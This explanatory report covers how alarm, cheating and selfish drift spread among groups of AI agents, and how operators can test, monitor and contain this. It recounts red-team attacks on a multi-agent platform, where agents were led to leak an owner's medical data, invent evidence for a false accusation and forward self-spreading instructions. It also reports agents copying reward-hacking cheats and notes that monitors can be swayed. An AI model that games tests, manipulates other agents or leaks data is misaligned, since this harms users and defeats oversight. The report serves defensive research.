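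Researchers therefore need both replays and live teams. If the alarmed tone raised the skipping rate by 12 points in replays but had almost no effect in live teams, researchers could check whether the live agents missed the message, read it too late or received a calming reply. If the effect were much larger in live teams, the obvious next step would be to test whether repeated messages or replies between teammates had amplified it.

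Companies could make replays more realistic by starting from saved moments in their agents' ordinary work, copied into a sandbox where a skipped check can do no harm. They should choose those moments at random, including uneventful ones. If they use only moments just before something went wrong, they will learn how agents behave when trouble has already begun, but a message expressing alarm may have quite a different effect when work is going normally.

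## Monitoring and containment in deployed systems

When several agents in a live system become alarmed, the operator has to act before anyone could run a full experiment, and the right action depends on the cause. If the agents are passing the alarm to one another, isolating its source protects the rest. If they are all reacting to the same broken log, isolation does not help and the operator has to repair the log. Isolation can also do harm, because the alarmed agent may be right, and cutting it off would keep a true warning from the others.

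### The held-message test

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and 60 of them are writing alarmed messages. A program picks 100 agents at random and, for an hour, holds back every message that other agents send them. The other 100 get their messages as usual. This is a live version of the muted control that Durupinar ran in the simulated crowd.

| Alarm where messages are held | Alarm where messages arrive | Most likely explanation |
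|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Messages were sustaining the alarm |
| 30% | 30% | A common cause |
| 20% | 30% | Some of each, or alarm that fades slowly |
| 10% | 10% | The cause has passed |

An operator can run this test only where a delay is harmless. Messages from people, orders to stop and notices that a file is in use should go through immediately, and the test should exclude agents that dispatch ambulances.

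If alarm falls to 10% only in the half where messages are held, isolating the most alarmed senders should help. The alarm may still have been justified, because the held messages may have contained true reports of a fault. If both halves stay at 30%, the operator should look for a common cause and can test a suspected one in the same way, for example by giving a random half of the agents a repaired copy of the log. If alarm then falls only in that half, the log was at least part of the cause.

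Alarm can outlast the messages that caused it, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of agents would be alarmed without any messages, and the other 20 points halve every 20 minutes once messages stop. Alarm in the held half is still at 24% after ten minutes, which is easy to mistake for no change, and falls to about 13% after an hour. But old messages stay in an agent's context, so the alarm may not fade at all, and the operator would then wrongly suspect a common cause. The operator can check for this by restarting some of the held agents from a state saved before the first alarmed message. If they become alarmed again with no messages to read, something else is alarming them.

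Leakage between the halves also hides part of the hold's effect. An agent whose messages are on hold may still read its teammates' alarm in a shared file. Agents in the held half also keep writing to the other half, and their messages become calmer as they do. Suppose messages add two percentage points of alarm for every three among the agents that send them. If alarm settles at 30% with no hold, it settles at 10% in the held half and 20% in the other during the hold. The gap between the halves is then 10 points, half the true effect of 20. Comparing both halves with the level before the test would reveal the drop, but the drop could also have come from a cause of alarm that happened to pass during that hour. It is better to hold messages for whole teams that have no contact with the teams left alone.

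Silence may itself alarm an agent that is waiting for a reply. Agents that share a chat are not independent, so a difference between two halves of one system can arise by chance. Operators should repeat the test in several teams or swap the halves next time.

### What to record

To run this test and make sense of the result, an operator needs to have recorded several things beforehand:

- which messages and files each agent opened, and when, since an agent may never read a message that reaches it
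- each agent's model version, instructions and tools, with the time of every change
- events that many agents met at once, such as outages, failed tests and new deadlines
- what each agent did, separately from what it wrote

Even without an experiment, these records can rule out some explanations. An agent that became alarmed before it had read any alarmed message can't have caught the alarm from one. Suppose 40 of the 60 alarmed agents fall into this group, and 38 of those 40 had switched to a new model version that morning, compared with only a third of the calm agents. The new version would then be the leading explanation for their alarm.

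Records of what agents read matter because a message can influence an agent without its wording appearing in what the agent writes. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes security testers' attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. In one attack, the tester asked an agent to pose as another agent's "onboarding buddy" and report back. Instead of forwarding the request, the agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and within five messages the target had revealed its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. Software that searched for copied phrases would have found none of the attacker's text after the first step, but a record of what the go-between read just before it wrote the questionnaire would have identified the attacker's message as the source.

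### Why ten alerts may be worth one

Operators may also let the agents raise alerts. Suppose a serious fault is present 1% of the time, and an agent raises an alert in 90% of those cases but also in 5% of cases without a fault. After one alert, the probability of a fault is about 15%. Three alerts from independent agents would raise it to 98%. But if the three agents are copies of one model that read the same log and always agree, the probability is still about 15%, because the extra alerts add no information.

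Agents that read each other's alerts are even less independent. In another Microsoft Research attack, the tester got one agent to post a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented evidence. Another agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. A monitor that counted complaints would have made the false accusation look widely supported.

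Operators should group alerts by what the agents had read, and treat several alerts from one model about one file as a single observation until someone checks the file.

A monitor is often a language model too, and if it reads the same text as the agents, that text may sway it. On Microsoft's platform, agents forwarded fabricated security alerts to their owners, so alarm can reach the people in charge through the agents they rely on for information. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments was much harder to fool, but it judged individual pieces of code and didn't face a long chat in which everyone agreed that cheating was fine, or the persuasive comments that built up in Hu and colleagues' chains. A cautious operator would have the monitor judge the logged actions before it reads any explanation, start it afresh for each case, and regularly slip in known violations to see whether it still catches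 them. A monitor from another company would help somewhat, though models from different companies often share leanings.

### What tests of single agents miss

Testing each agent alone before release will miss behavior that appears only in a group. In an experiment by Anthropic, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models.

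Groups can fail even if their members don't influence each other. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, this produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this might have caused little trouble, but many similar agents did the same.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, reports that conformity and collusion-like behavior appeared often in repeated trials, and that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them. Vaid recommends that tests of new models let agents see other agents' graded work. If a group test finds a problem, repeating it with the channels closed, as in the held-message test, shows whether messages are part of the cause.

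### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried several ways to stop a state from spreading. The table shows some of the results, which can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from honest agents in large networks (Vaid) | Agents that cheated | 30% | 12% |
| Two warnings in a team chat (Vaid) | Agents that cheated | 61 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
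| Four calm agents in a crowd (Durupinar) | Appraisals in a panic | 77% | 69% |
| Repeating the instructions (Chang and colleagues) | Rise in Machiavellianism, Llama | 36 points | 45 points |
| Repeating them with trait reminders (Chang and colleagues) | Rise in Machiavellianism, Llama | 36 points | 4 points |

Vaid's warnings named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. In the team chats, one warning cut the number of cheating agents from 61 to 12 of 80, and another cut it to 2. The network comparison had 764 agents on each side, but they came from only four networks with warnings and four without, which makes the result less certain. Planted honest agents also made up a quarter of each network, a larger share than most real systems could count on.

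Warnings worked much less well once the record marked a cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat was marked this way, compared with 20% if it had no label. In another experiment, an honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents cheated with it, 81 without). That record also marked the cheat as accepted, which may explain the failure better than the note's placement does. A warning therefore has to arrive before the automated check accepts the cheat, which leaves little time when checks take seconds.

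This is another reason not to isolate every agent that sounds alarmed. A monitor that checks only tone may mistake an agent reporting a faulty test for one spreading panic.

Durupinar replaced some of the 24 agents in the burning-building scenario with calm, organized ones, which called out reassurance in almost every appraisal. Panic among the other agents fell only from 77% to 75% with two calm agents and to 69% with four. Outward signs of alarm fell further, from 46% to 31%. The building's alarm may itself have caused most of the panic, which calm neighbors could do little to reduce. Calm agents might help more in the line scene, where panic clearly spread from agent to agent, but Durupinar tested them only in the building.

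Repeating an agent's instructions may not stop it from drifting towards selfish behavior. In the three-player games, Chang and colleagues repeated the default player's instructions before every reply, and the drift usually got worse. DeepSeek's score for Machiavellianism rose by 38 points instead of 25. Qwen's rose by 7 points with the repetition, after falling by 8 without it. Chang and colleagues argue that a model's cooperative habits are not in its written instructions, so repeating those instructions can't restore them. Another, simpler explanation is that the repetition itself encouraged competition, because the instructions began "You are a competitive game player".

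Their alternative was to identify the model's existing traits before the game, then add statements of those traits to the repeated instructions. For example, the instructions for an agreeable model included a statement that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. This did better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons, and DeepSeek's rise in Machiavellianism disappeared. Some drift remained, as Llama still agreed 20 points more often that the end justifies the means, compared with 31 points without any remedy.

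These results probably overstate how well the reminders work, because the statements came from the same collection as the questions that measured the traits. A model that has just read that kindness is important will agree with similar statements. Counting how often the player betrayed its opponents would be a fairer test. The reminders don't seem to have made players easy to exploit, since in three of the four models, players with reminders won more often than players that had only the repeated instructions.

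The most effective remedy, which also took the least effort, was a paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to agents' standing instructions. It warned of "mind viruses", patterns of thought that promote their own spread. Almost no agent with this warning took up a self-spreading message. In many cases, the warned agent even persuaded the infected one to delete the message from its own file.

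量子位's *啧，A社实验在Agent之间传播“思维病毒”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that without the warning, messages that asked for an action infected between 43% and 81% of agents per round, depending on the round and the model. The researchers then bred messages to overcome the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 variants, none had spread for more than one round.

The warning works because these messages include an unusual request to pass them on. Alarmed messages and cheating code contain no such request, so the warning would probably do little against panic or reward hacking. It could also lead agents to ignore a genuine security notice that includes a request to tell their teammates.

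Agents were also less likely to spread a message if they had coding tasks, mostly because they got absorbed in the work and forgot to mention it. They were more suspicious when they believed they were talking on a social network. The researchers could not breed a successful message for their own copy of Moltbook. On the real site, they found several attempts to spread such a message, but no sign that any had spread very successfully.

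### What nobody has tried yet

In Vaid's experiments, agents often copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Vaid leaves to future research the question of whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. A good test would compare teams that can read the rejected code, teams that see only a notice that a submission broke the rules, and teams whose record has no trace of it. The notice might work best because agents would learn of the rule without being shown a method, though it might also prompt some of them to look for one.

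Deleting the entry would not help agents that have already read the code, because it is still in their contexts. The operator would have to restart those agents and keep a copy of the deleted entry where agents can't reach it, so that investigators could still find out what happened.

Vaid also suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This should remove the false approval that made cheats so attractive and warnings so ineffective, but it wouldn't stop agents from copying unlabeled code.

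Nobody has shown whether these remedies work together, or whether a remedy for one state helps with another. A second warning might reduce cheating further, but repeated warnings about a harmless fault could increase alarm. Operators who try several measures at once won't know which one helped unless they randomly choose which teams get each one.

### What researchers and companies recommend

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the broadest set of recommendations. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report in February 2025, with contributors from universities and several AI companies. The report criticizes developing and testing AI systems in isolation, and calls for tests of manipulation, collusion and the overriding of safeguards in groups of agents. It also calls for researchers to check how well such tests match real deployments. Its technical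 proposals include secure protocols for interactions between agents and ways to keep networks stable when some members are hostile.

The recommendations for governments are to support research, evaluations of groups of agents, new kinds of documentation, limits on development and deployment, and rules on liability for harm that no single system caused. Liability would depend partly on whether the behavior spread by contagion or had a common cause. If one company's agent talks another company's agent into breaking the law, the first company may bear some of the blame. If both agents broke the law because of a fault in the model they share, it makes more sense to hold the developer liable. The logs would be the main evidence in either case.

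Microsoft Research recommends more specific containment measures: records of which agent told what to whom, limits on how fast and how many times agents can pass a message on, quarantine when something seems to be spreading, and a reliable way for people to step in. It also advises checking whether several sources are independent. In its tests, attackers used three fake accounts to confirm one another's story, and many agents believed them. One agent that didn't replied that agreement among the accounts did not make them trustworthy.

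One attack provides some evidence for limiting how many steps a message can travel between agents. A single message told each agent to reveal private data and forward the instructions. It reached all six agents in the test and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit a cap on their number of actions. A limit of two or three steps should have stopped it much sooner. But the count has to include messages influenced by the original as well as copies of it. Otherwise, an agent that rewrites the message, as the "onboarding buddy" did, will reset the count.

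Such limits would also slow useful messages. After the attacks began, one agent on the platform wrote a post urging others to protect private information. It became one of the most popular posts, and agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research credits the post with making the network more resistant. We can't tell how much of the change came from the post and how much from the agents' own experience of the attacks without a comparison run in which no agent saw the post.

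As of August 2026, Anthropic holds that neither more intelligent models nor better-aligned individual ones will solve these problems by themselves. It calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, as reputation and courts do on people, and for computer systems redesigned for users that can copy themselves. It offers few details and describes both as open problems. The details of a reputation system matter, because agents on Microsoft's platform used its vote-based one to amplify a false accusation and bury the objection to it.

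The two companies also differ on how much agents should trust each other. Microsoft Research wants models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this could make group decisions worse, because the right answer often depended on one agent's word against what all the others thought they knew, and a more suspicious group would be even less likely to listen. Anthropic expects that simply making agents more skeptical would fix the problem of trusting other agents too much but make them more likely to ignore a lone agent that is right. An operator could avoid part of this dilemma by letting agents check claims for themselves, for example by giving them all access to the original test results.
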